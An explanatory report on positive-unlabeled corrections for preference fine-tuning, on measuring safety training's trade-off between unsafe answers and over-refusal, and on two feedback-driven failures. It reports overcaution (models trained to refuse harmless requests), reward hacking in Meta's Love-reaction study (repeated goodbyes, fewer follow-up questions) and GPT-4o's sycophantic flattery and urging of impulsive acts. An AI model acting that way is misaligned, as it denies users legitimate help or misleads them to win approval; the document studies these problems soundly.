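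The audit is a better source for P. If people judge 200 random losers and accept 98 of them, those 98 are a random sample of the responses that the correction must cancel. A model can easily memorise a sample that small, so the clamp matters even more.

### Treating other users' writing as unlabeled

Robotics researchers used PU learning to train reward models before it was applied to preference data. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot arm from a few hundred successful demonstrations and nearly 8,000 unlabeled attempts, some of which had also succeeded. With the PU correction, the arm's average return rose from 173 to 214 on a sliding task and from 232 to 257 on a stacking task. The demonstrations were chosen at random from the successful attempts, so the assumption held by design.

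Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, brought the correction to BCO. Their aim is to make a model write like a particular user. They treat that user's past writing as desirable and other people's writing as unlabeled. Treating all the other writing as undesirable would train the model to avoid whatever the user has in common with everyone else, such as knowing what a headline looks like. Their method, C-BPO, minimises

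D + max( 0, U − αP ) / (1 − α)

This is the corrected BCO loss with the clamp, and α takes the place of the contamination rate. (It is unrelated to the α in PRO.) They estimate α before training:

1. Turn each piece of writing into an embedding.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish the user's writing from other people's.
3. Average its scores on some of the user's writing that it has not seen.
4. Average its scores on the other people's writing, and divide by the first average.

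If the averages are 0.8 and 0.2, α is 0.25.

C-BPO also keeps a separate running average of the implied reward for each class and uses the midpoint of the two averages as the reference point δ. Ma and colleagues argue that BCO's estimate of δ drifts towards the larger class. But the BCO formula they give is already the midpoint of two class averages, so C-BPO's advantage may come mainly from smoothing out noise in small batches.

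They tested the method with Mistral-7B on five writing tasks. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words the model's text shares with what the user wrote. "Supervised" means ordinary fine-tuning on the user's past writing.

| Task | Supervised | KTO | BCO | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
| Product reviews | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
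| Reddit posts | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO did worse than supervised fine-tuning on all five tasks, and worse than the starting model on headlines and titles. C-BPO scored highest on every task, 0.006 to 0.020 above a DPO-based method that generates its own negative examples.

Contamination can't be the whole explanation. These experiments used equal amounts of the user's and other people's writing, so the PU correction would leave KTO's minimum unchanged, yet KTO did worst. The subtraction in C-BPO also strengthens the push towards the user's own writing, which may explain part of its advantage. At α = 0.5, this push no longer fades as the writing becomes more likely, which is also true of supervised fine-tuning. Adding a supervised loss to ordinary BCO would show how much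 of the gain comes from the stronger push.

### Overlap and the amount of other people's writing

Ma and colleagues also varied how similar the other people's writing was to the user's, choosing the most similar examples, the least similar or a random selection. KTO and BCO performed clearly worse when the writing was similar, as one would expect if they were suppressing shared habits. Even with the least similar writing, they performed worse than supervised fine-tuning. C-BPO performed better than supervised fine-tuning in all three cases, and its advantage was largest when the writing was least similar. The best α was higher for similar writing and lower for dissimilar writing. For the random selection, the estimated α was close to the best value.

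Another test directly measured what the models had learned to avoid. The researchers first trained a model on a group of similar users and then personalised it to one of them. BCO made the other users' writing much less likely, even though it was similar to the target user's. C-BPO reduced this effect.

More unlabeled writing did not always help. For 40 users with long histories, using 1.5 times as much writing from other people as from the user gave worse results than using equal amounts when less than half of the user's history was available, and better results only with more of that history. Without the separate running averages, the 1.5 ratio with a short history did worse than supervised fine-tuning.

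### Whether α is still a class prior

In ordinary feedback data, people can measure the contamination rate by counting. If they read 200 losing responses and find 98 acceptable, the rate is 49%. In C-BPO, α is not a share of this kind, because the target user wrote none of the other people's texts. A headline may match the user's knowledge of the format but not their taste in puns, which makes it only partly "positive". Ma and colleagues accept this and call α an "empirical correction coefficient".

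Their estimate also depends on the classifier. If the embeddings capture little about style, the classifier gives similar scores to everyone and α approaches 1. Better embeddings would lower α for the same texts. This makes α more accurately a setting for how much shared behaviour to protect. The experiments suggest that the estimate is a good starting value, but they don't show that PU theory's guarantees apply to it. Thumbs and comparisons have a true rate, so measuring that rate makes more sense.

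### Findings that radiologists leave out

The same problem occurs in medical reports, where someone can check the answer. A radiologist examining a chest X-ray to see whether a tube is in place may not mention a slightly enlarged heart. A model trained on such reports learns to leave out such findings too.

In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) asked two radiologists to review images from the CheXpert dataset and counted a finding as present if either radiologist saw it.

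| Finding | Present but not mentioned, as a share of all cases present | Present, as a share of reports that don't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 43.8% | 7.2% |
| Partial lung collapse | 38.2% | 9.9% |
| Fluid around the lung | 11.3% | 19.8% |

The contamination rates in the last column are in the opposite order to the values in the first. Radiologists rarely failed to mention fluid, but fluid was so common in this sample that many of the reports that didn't mention it were still wrong. Knowing how often people fail to label a good example is therefore not enough to calculate the contamination rate.

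For training, the researchers take a report written by the model and have another language model produce two versions, one that mentions a finding and one that omits it. If the original report mentions the finding, the first version should win. Otherwise the pair is unlabeled. Their method, PU-DPO, minimises

αM + max( 0, A − αB )

M is the DPO loss for preferring the version with the finding, averaged over images whose reports mention it. B is the loss for preferring the version without the finding, over the same images, and A is that loss over all images.

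Here α is the share of all images in the batch that have the finding, including the labeled ones. It is higher than the contamination rate, and using that rate as α would make the correction too weak. If a batch has 32 labeled and 32 unlabeled images and 20% of the unlabeled ones have the finding, α is (32 + 6.4) / 64 = 0.6.

Kobayashi and colleagues use this batch to show how the correction works. Suppose the model already gives the version with the finding a 90% chance of winning whenever the finding is present. The 6.4 hidden cases push the model towards leaving the finding out, with a total strength of 0.09. Under the corrected loss, the 32 labelled cases push the other way with a strength of 0.15. The difference of 0.06 is exactly the push that fully labelled data would have given.

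### Random omissions and real ones

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the method on images with confirmed labels, half of them positive. They removed the mention of the finding from a random share of the positive reports before training the models. The table shows how many true cases the models reported when tested on 5,000 images for each finding.

| Mentions removed | Fluid, DPO | Fluid, PU-DPO | Enlarged heart, DPO | Enlarged heart, PU-DPO |
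|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 76% | 77% | 80% |
| 10% | 73% | 77% | 79% | 79% |
| 20% | 69% | 76% | 75% | 81% |
| 30% | 73% | 76% | 68% | 78% |

PU-DPO kept finding about as many cases as it did with complete reports. With 30% of mentions removed, DPO found fewer enlarged hearts than the 70% the original model found before any training, so it had learned to avoid a correct statement. DPO's decline was less regular for fluid, and each result comes from a single training run. Dr-DPO, a method designed for noisy preferences in general, found only 63% of fluid cases at the highest removal rate. It reduces the influence of pairs with a high loss, but once a model has learned to omit a finding, the pairs that taught it to do so don't have a high loss.

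The correction lowered accuracy on images without the heart finding. With 30% removed, PU-DPO correctly left the finding out for 87% of these images, compared with 91% for DPO.

The researchers trained three models on each of two datasets of real reports. PU-DPO's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was higher than DPO's in 17 of 18 comparisons and equal in the other. Many of the gains were about one percentage point. These tests used labels from the original reports, so they provide little evidence about findings that radiologists had left out.

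A smaller set of 500 studies, judged by five radiologists, tests that directly. PU-DPO recovered noticeably more omitted cases of partial lung collapse than DPO, but no more omitted cases of enlarged heart, probably because the random-sample assumption failed for that condition. Images with a reported enlarged heart differed significantly from those with an unreported one (p = 0.016), perhaps because radiologists leave out the mild cases. The same test detected no difference for lung collapse or fluid, although the 20 unreported cases of fluid were too few to rule one out.

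The same correction for the same finding therefore worked on random omissions but failed on real ones. Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge that the test set is small, but this result is the clearest warning for anyone who wants to use comparison winners as the known positives.

### Estimating the contamination rate

The audit's judgements of a random sample of negatives give the most reliable estimate of the share that are good responses. The sample must come from the same data, because the share can differ widely between datasets. In the review by two radiologists, 7.2% of reports that didn't mention an enlarged heart had missed one. In the set judged by five, the share was at least 22%.

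When nobody can judge a sample, a classifier can estimate the labelling rate, which here is the share of good responses that get a thumbs-up. Elkan and Noto train a classifier to separate labelled from unlabelled examples, then estimate the rate by averaging its scores on labelled examples it hasn't seen. If 4,000 of 1,000,000 responses have a thumbs-up and the average score is 0.5%, the service has about 4,000 / 0.005 = 800,000 good responses, and about 80% of the responses without a thumbs-up are good.

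This calculation assumes that the classifier can recognise good responses with certainty, which Kiryo and colleagues call unrealistic. A classifier that learned nothing would score every response at 0.4%, and the calculation would estimate that all 1,000,000 were good. The method also requires that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from one population. Elkan and Noto note that if the two sets were collected separately, the share of positives cannot be identified without further assumptions.

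Kobayashi and colleagues used best-bin estimation, which looks only at the highest scores. For each possible cut-off, it divides the share of unlabeled examples above the cut-off by the share of known positives above it, and takes the smallest result:

ratio = c + (1 − c) × (share of negatives above the cut-off) / (share of positives above it)

The ratio above a cut-off equals c if no negatives score above it, and is too high otherwise. The estimates for mild lung collapse were 8.7% on the left, 11.2% on the right and 11.5% on both sides. Together they imply unreported mild cases in about 31% of images. The five radiologists found lung collapse of any kind, reported or not, in roughly the same share of images, which suggests the estimates were too high.

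When the positives are comparison winners, the estimated contamination rate can instead be too low. Suppose 40% of winners score above a cut-off that no bad response reaches, but only 20% of acceptable losers do. If 49% of losers are acceptable, 9.8% of all losers score above the cut-off, and the estimated contamination rate is 9.8 / 40, or about 25%.

### Guessing too high or too low

A guess that is too low leaves some good responses among the negatives. If the true rate is 49% and the guess is 30%, good responses still make up (0.49 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 27% of what the loss treats as bad. A guess that is too high adds an upward push on all responses that resemble the desirable examples, including bad ones. With U = 0.80 and P = 1.10, a guess of 60% gives an estimated loss per bad response of 0.35, compared with 0.51 at the true rate of 49%. The estimate reaches zero at a guess of about 73%,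 and the clamp applies above that.

du Plessis and colleagues calculated the effect for a classifier that minimises its error rate. If the true share of positives among the unlabeled examples is π and the guess is g, the classifier behaves as if the share were

(2g − π) / (2g − 2π + 1)

Training fails completely if the guess is half the true share or less. For example, if the true share is 20% and the guess is 10%, training no longer rewards the classifier for calling anything positive. Errors in the guess matter little when positives are common. If the true share is 90%, a guess of 80% has the same effect as a share of 87.5%. A rough estimate is therefore enough for a team with a strong model, most of whose losing responses are acceptable. With KTO and equal total weights, the guess has no effect.

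PU-DPO shows the trade-off in practice. The researchers balanced the training set so that half of the images showed fluid, which made the true α 0.5. They then removed 20% of the mentions and trained with three values of α.

| Method | True cases reported | Absent findings correctly left out | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69% | 96% | 0.80 |
| PU-DPO, α = 0.4 | 69% | 96% | 0.79 |
| PU-DPO, α = 0.5 | 76% | 95% | 0.84 |
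| PU-DPO, α = 0.6 | 81% | 93% | 0.86 |

The low value removed all the benefit, while the high one increased both the number of cases found and the number of false alarms. Kobayashi and colleagues call a low guess "a safe strategy" in the main text but recommend a slightly high one in an appendix. Both can be right, because a low guess is safer when the worst mistake is to say something false, and a high one when it is to leave something out. For a chat assistant, guessing high protects ordinary good answers but also lets more bad ones through.

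### Simpler ways to clean the negatives

Anyone who still has the original comparisons can avoid the problem by training with DPO. DPO uses only the fact that one response was better than the other, so the label is still correct when the losing response is acceptable.

If the examples have to stay separate, the obvious alternative is to drop the doubtful negatives. A language-model judge can do this even if it is biased towards calling responses good. Of 1,000 losers, 490 of them acceptable, the most accurate judge in the study by Hong and colleagues would keep about 53 acceptable ones and 314 bad ones, reducing the contamination rate from 49% to about 15%. It would also drop 196 correctly labelled failures, probably the subtle ones, so the model would mainly learn to avoid obvious mistakes.

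PU learning can also help check a judge's verdicts before anyone trains on them. In *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) reverse the verdicts that least resemble the ones people have confirmed. With Mistral-7B as the judge, this raised agreement with people by 8 to 26 percentage points across six types of question. On the type with the largest gain, Mistral had been right only 37.6% of the time, so reversing every verdict would have worked almost as well. Better judges gained less, and another judge, Llemma, lost 12 points on one type of question.

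If raters scored the responses, a score threshold can filter the losing ones without a judge. Keeping only those that scored 1 or 2 out of 5 removes most of the acceptable ones, provided the raters used the scale consistently.

Label smoothing treats every undesirable label as slightly uncertain, for example as 90% bad and 10% good. With BCO, this stops the model from pushing a response's score below −2.2, which is a sensible limit when about 10% of the responses labeled undesirable are actually good. If 49% are good and the smoothing is set to match, the limit rises to −0.04, and the model learns almost nothing from the undesirable labels. Smoothing can't distinguish the good responses from the bad ones, so it limits the penalty on both equally.

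Elkan and Noto offer a more selective version that counts each unlabeled example as partly good and partly bad, according to its own score. If g is the classifier's probability that an example is labelled and l is the labelling rate, the good part is

w = [ (1 − l) / l ] × [ g / (1 − g) ]

With a labelling rate of 65%, a loser with g = 0.6 counts as 81% good and one with g = 0.2 counts as 13% good. The first would push the model slightly towards similar responses instead of away from them. These weights depend on the same random-sample assumption as the PU correction, so comparison winners distort them too.

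Dropping losers can also bring back prompt mismatch. Most acceptable losers come from easy prompts, so the remaining negatives are mainly answers to hard prompts, while the desirable examples still cover both. Also dropping the winner paired with each removed loser keeps the prompts matched but discards good examples. If the winners are kept, the prompt weights need to be recalculated after the cleaning.

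## Testing what the fine-tuned model has learned to avoid

Setting the class weights, matching the prompts and cleaning the negatives all depend on estimates. The training loss doesn't show whether these estimates are accurate, because it falls as the model fits the labels, even when the labels are wrong. Held-out feedback has the same errors as the training data, so the test needs responses that people have judged independently.

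### Two error rates

A natural-ratio test set is a random sample of live responses, judged by people who cannot see how users reacted. The audit's sample will do if none of its prompts are in the training data. The team calculates the implied reward r of each response by running it through the tuned model and the reference model. The team then calculates two error rates, first overall and then for each topic:

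- the share of acceptable responses that fine-tuning has made less likely
- the share of bad responses that fine-tuning has not made less likely

Suppose a service has 1,000 test responses, 800 of them acceptable. Its developers use KTO to train two models on the same balanced data, one with equal class weights and one with λ_D = 0.5, which raises the share of good labels a kind of response needs before training makes it more likely. (The numbers are invented.)

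| Test responses | Number | Errors, equal weights | Errors, λ_D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions, acceptable | 600 | 30 (5%) | 36 (6%) |
| Everyday questions, bad | 100 | 50 (50%) | 30 (30%) |
| Medical questions, acceptable | 200 | 20 (10%) | 104 (52%) |
| Medical questions, bad | 100 | 80 (80%) | 10 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 180 (18%) | 180 (18%) |

Both models have an accuracy of 82%, but they avoid different things. The model with equal weights has learned little about bad medical answers. The other model has learned to avoid nearly all bad medical answers, but also more than half of the acceptable ones, so it may now refuse ordinary questions about drug doses. Its 17.5% error rate across all acceptable responses doesn't show that almost all of the errors are in medical answers.

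Another reason accuracy is a poor measure here is that an untrained copy of the reference model would score 80%, since it makes no response less likely and 80% of the responses are acceptable.

Each error rate is calculated from only one class, so the class ratio of the test set doesn't affect it. The natural ratio is needed to work out how many responses are affected. For the travel assistant, where 95% of answers are good, an error rate of 10% on acceptable answers affects 95 in every 1,000 answers, while an error rate of 50% on bad answers affects 25.

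A random sample of 1,000 of that assistant's answers would contain only about 50 bad ones, so any rate measured on the bad answers would have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, even before they are split by topic. The team can judge more live answers and add only the bad ones to the test set, as long as it weights good and bad answers by their original proportions when calculating any overall figure.

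### When a lower probability is harmless

Some acceptable responses become less likely even when training goes well. Suppose a model has three good ways to phrase an answer, each with a probability of 30%, and a bad answer with a probability of 10%. Training raises the first phrasing to 60% and lowers the other two to 19% each and the bad answer to 2%. The chance of an acceptable answer rises from 90% to 98%, but two-thirds of the acceptable answers in a sample from the reference model become less likely.

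Response length also affects r, because r adds up over all the tokens. If each token becomes 1% less likely, a 300-token response becomes about 20 times less likely. Dividing r by the number of tokens distinguishes this slight drift from a strong push against a particular response.

The team should therefore also generate new responses to the test prompts with the tuned model and have people judge them. If nearly all are acceptable, the model has probably only lost some variety. If many are refusals or vague answers, it has learned to avoid something useful. The implied rewards are still useful because they show what the model has stopped writing, while the new responses show only what it writes now.

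### Comparing several settings

A single run can't show whether another setting would have been better. With BCO, a team could try each effective ratio (0.75, 1 and 4/3) at each assumed contamination rate (30%, 49% and 60%), for a total of nine runs.

KTO needs fewer, because the correction for contamination only changes its effective ratio. If the ratio is ρ and the assumed contamination rate is c, the corrected loss has the same minimum as the uncorrected loss with a ratio of

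ρ(1 − c) + c

For example, a ratio of 4/3 with an assumed rate of 49% is equivalent to a ratio of 1.17 with no correction. Varying the class weights therefore covers both choices.

A test that varies one part of the training data should keep everything else the same. For example, *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes safety training for a small Portuguese-language model, kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers in every run and varied only the share of general data, from 10% to 60% in six steps.

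At least one setting needs repeating with a different random seed. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same data with two seeds and found that refusal rates on harmless requests differed by up to eight percentage points. They also found that later checkpoints could refuse fewer harmless requests but give more unsafe answers, so the comparison should include checkpoints from several stages of training.

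The team can drop any setting that does worse than another on both error rates. The choice among the rest depends on which errors do more harm in each topic. The team should then measure the chosen model on new test responses, because the best of nine results is likely to be partly luck.

### Changing the share of refusals

The best published evidence on measuring both kinds of error comes from safety training, where several studies count both the harmful requests a model answers and the harmless requests it refuses. Most of these studies train the model to imitate every example, so the share of refusals is not a ratio of desirable to undesirable examples. In both cases, though, the question is what else a model learns to avoid when one kind of example becomes more common.

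Early results suggested that fine-tuning data needs only a small share of refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues, in which a model fine-tuned on data with about 5% refusals responded safely to roughly 95% of toxic prompts. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) used 10%, with 200 harmful requests and 1,800 general ones.

More recent experiments show a possible downside of adding refusals to the training data. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained four models on 1,024 general examples and between 256 and 2,048 responses to harmful requests. In one version these responses were bare refusals, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." In another they explained the harm without an apology or a statement of refusal. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and on the harmless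 half of XSTest, whose prompts resemble harmful ones.

| Safety examples | Share of training data | Harmless answered, bare refusals | Harmful answered, bare refusals | Harmless answered, explanations | Harmful answered, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20% | 48% | 3% | 71% | 2% |
| 512 | 33% | 32% | 0% | 75% | 2% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 24% | 1% | 71% | 3% |
| 2,048 | 67% | 16% | 1% | 70% | 2% |

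With 256 bare refusals, the model already answered almost no harmful requests. Adding more refusals brought little benefit and made the model refuse most harmless requests. All four models would have scored excellently on a safety test alone.

When the safety examples included explanations, their share of the training data made little difference to Llama. Kim and Kim argue that stock refusals teach a model to react to dangerous-sounding words. In one of their examples, a model trained on refusals followed by explanations would not explain how to blow up a balloon. The share mattered somewhat for Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 65% of the harmless prompts after training on 256 explanations but 54% after training on 2,048. The total amount of training also grew with the number of safety examples, so the share may not account for the whole effect.

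Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrate RLHF*, found a similar pattern with DPO. They mixed safety data with about 260,000 general examples and tested Llama-3-8B on 10,000 difficult prompts from a search app. The original model gave safe responses to 54% of them. Training with 20,000 safety examples raised this to 71% without lowering the model's average score on general benchmarks. With 60,000 examples, safety rose only to 78%, and the average benchmark score fell from 67% to 60%. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they don't measure how often the model refused harmless requests.

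### Equal numbers do not guarantee balance

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested whether adding an equal number of harmless examples to safety training data prevents unnecessary refusals. They sampled 64 responses from Llama-3-8B to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and kept the 2,388 prompts that succeeded sometimes but not always. They then trained the model on its own safe responses to the half that had succeeded most often. In another run, they added the same number of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, paired with the model's own helpful answers.

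| Training data | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless jailbreak-style requests refused | Ordinary harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Jailbreaks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes, 1:1 | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

The harmless lookalikes helped a lot, but the model still refused more than twice as many jailbreak-style harmless requests as before training. The jailbreak examples don't account for the entire increase, because fine-tuning on ordinary prompts alone, the control in the second row, added ten percentage points to these refusals.

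The choice of examples mattered even at the same 1:1 ratio. When Gupta and colleagues used a random half of the jailbreaks instead of the most successful half, the model refused only 30.0% of the harmless lookalikes, but 7.9% of jailbreaks succeeded.

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tested combinations of 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples and 600 to 1,400 examples meant to prevent unnecessary refusals, and also found the best balance with equal numbers, at 1,200 of each. However, Gupta and colleagues' results show that equal numbers don't guarantee balanced behaviour elsewhere.

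In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that the share of safety examples in the training data is a poor guide to their effect unless their quality is also known. Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on one of seven ordinary tasks, gave unsafe answers to an average of 20.2% of harmful requests. Adding 1% of randomly chosen safety examples from the Aegis dataset reduced this to 7.5%. The same amount from BeaverTails increased it to 59.2%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noisy examples. Adding more BeaverTails data made the model even less safe.

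Harmless examples also work better when they resemble the requests the model wrongly refuses. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that 248 harmless examples built around the words and phrases that triggered refusals gave a better balance between safety and usefulness than about 22,000 general examples. For *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, restoring the share of general data fixed most unnecessary refusals, but the model still refused some requests about helping a friend in crisis until its developers repeated examples of that kind more often.

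### Testing both sides of a boundary

The clearest test uses pairs of requests on the same subject, one that the model should answer and one that it should refuse. López-Ávila and colleagues built 1,539 such pairs about politics. In one pair, the first request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the second asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement of the policy was malicious. They wanted Qwen3-8B to answer the first and refuse the second.

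Training on about 40,000 refusals of political persuasion reduced unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks from 26.3% to 0.1%. But the model refused 74% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 2%, so its safety score came largely from refusing too much.

In a separate comparison, adding about 5,000 harmless political questions reduced refusals of the harmless half of the pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of the harmful half also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful the extra answers are. Measuring both halves reveals the trade-off, which a breakdown by topic might miss because every request in both halves is about politics.

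The source of the harmless answers also affected how often the model refused harmless prompts. When about 5,000 general answers came from another dataset, the model refused 15.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Replacing them with Qwen's own answers, which were automatically checked to exclude refusals, reduced this rate to 5.2% but modestly increased unsafe responses.

For the service with medical questions, one request in such a pair could ask for the safe dose of a painkiller and the other for a dose that would secretly harm someone. If a change in class weights makes acceptable answers to both less likely, or refusals of both more likely, the model has learned to react to the subject rather than the user's intention.

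### Meta's Love reactions

In Meta's work on user feedback, Han and colleagues trained a model on a rare positive signal, the Love reaction (a heart). They raised the share of responses with this reaction from 0.1% to 10%, which gave them 100,000 responses with a heart and 900,000 without one, and they counted those without as negative.

They chose the heart because it was most strongly linked to people returning to the service. Among new users, giving hearts to an extra 10% of responses on the first day went with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts would bring people back.

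On later conversations, the reward model scored responses that had received a heart higher than those that hadn't 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and it sometimes penalised valid refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a refusal. Han and colleagues tried removing the examples responsible with a safety classifier, but this barely helped. They left most of the data unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward to protect refusals.

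They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted Love reactions. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight for Love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users in an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random.

| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
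|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Both models trained for Love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Their tone became more cheerful, but their responses stayed about the same length. The version with the highest Love weight sometimes answered nonsense with repeated goodbyes. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

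Since Love reactions are rare, a 28% increase means about 280 more per million responses. The 95% confidence interval for this increase runs from roughly 19% to 37%, while the interval for the smaller increase runs from about 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may send many.

The helpfulness scores fell by about 5% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. The reward model was trained on comparisons, so the difference between two scores corresponds to the odds that an annotator prefers one response to the other. At a difference of 0.25, the larger of the two drops, an annotator should prefer the higher-scoring response about 56% of the time.

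Safety violations rose slightly, as one might expect from a reward that penalises refusals, but unnecessary refusals did not fall steadily. On 1,000 test prompts, for example, changes this small would be within the margin of error. The separate safety reward may have prevented a larger rise in violations.

### What the class ratio can explain

Resampling changed the reward model's scores, but it is unlikely to have caused the goodbyes. If an average message has a 0.1% chance of receiving a heart, one containing "bye" has about twice that, or 0.2%. Resampling raises these to about 10% and 18%. The message containing "bye" scores higher either way, so the language model would have learned to prefer it even without resampling.

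The same applies to refusals. Suppose a valid refusal has a 0.02% chance of receiving a heart. Resampling raises that to about 2%, which is still well below the 10% for an average message. Removing unsafe responses that received hearts wouldn't solve this either, because it wouldn't give hearts to any refusals. That may be why filtering had so little effect.

The class ratio could have affected how well the reward model learned these patterns. At the natural rate, a million examples would have included only about 1,000 Love reactions instead of 100,000. With so few, the reward model might have learned the preference for goodbyes less precisely, but nothing in the data would have led it to prefer follow-up questions.

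The choice of signal is a much better explanation. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so a heart is partly a sign that the conversation is ending. A useful follow-up question keeps the conversation going, so it is less likely to get a heart. Counting responses without a heart as negative then makes that question an undesirable example. Love reactions also increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, which suggests that the signal rewarded emotional tone more than general usefulness.

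The three language models differed in the weight on the Love reward but not in the class ratio of its training data, so the study doesn't separate these explanations experimentally. A direct test would train reward models on the same Love reactions at class priors of 1%, 10% and 50%, then compare their scores for farewells, follow-up questions and valid refusals. Another reward model could be trained on reviewers' judgements with the class prior fixed at 10%. If the farewells disappeared only when reviewers' judgements replaced Love reactions, the class ratio would not be the cause.

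The data format is probably not the cause either. In a smaller experiment, Han and colleagues kept one response from each comparison in a public dataset and trained a reward model on the resulting single labels. It predicted people's preferences only 3% less accurately than a model trained on full comparisons, and the gap was marginal with more than 100,000 examples. Those labels came from people judging helpfulness, whereas Love reactions record something narrower.

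### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public failure with thumbs ratings. On April 25, 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user feedback probably made the problem worse. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback.

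Neither account attributes the problem to the class ratio or gives the number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings OpenAI used. The weights OpenAI discusses determine how much each reward counts, so they are not class weights. Rebalancing the ratings would not by itself have fixed the problem. If users are more likely to approve of an answer because it agrees with them, answers that agree with the user will still have a higher share of thumbs-up than other answers in a balanced dataset.

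The tests before release had the same weakness as the training signal. OpenAI's A/B tests used thumbs ratings, preferences between responses and usage patterns, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The automatic tests generally looked good too, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

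A natural-ratio test set could have helped if it had included cases where the user was wrong and the judges had assessed accuracy instead of user satisfaction. The most informative figure would have been the share of polite, correct disagreements that the update made less likely. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.
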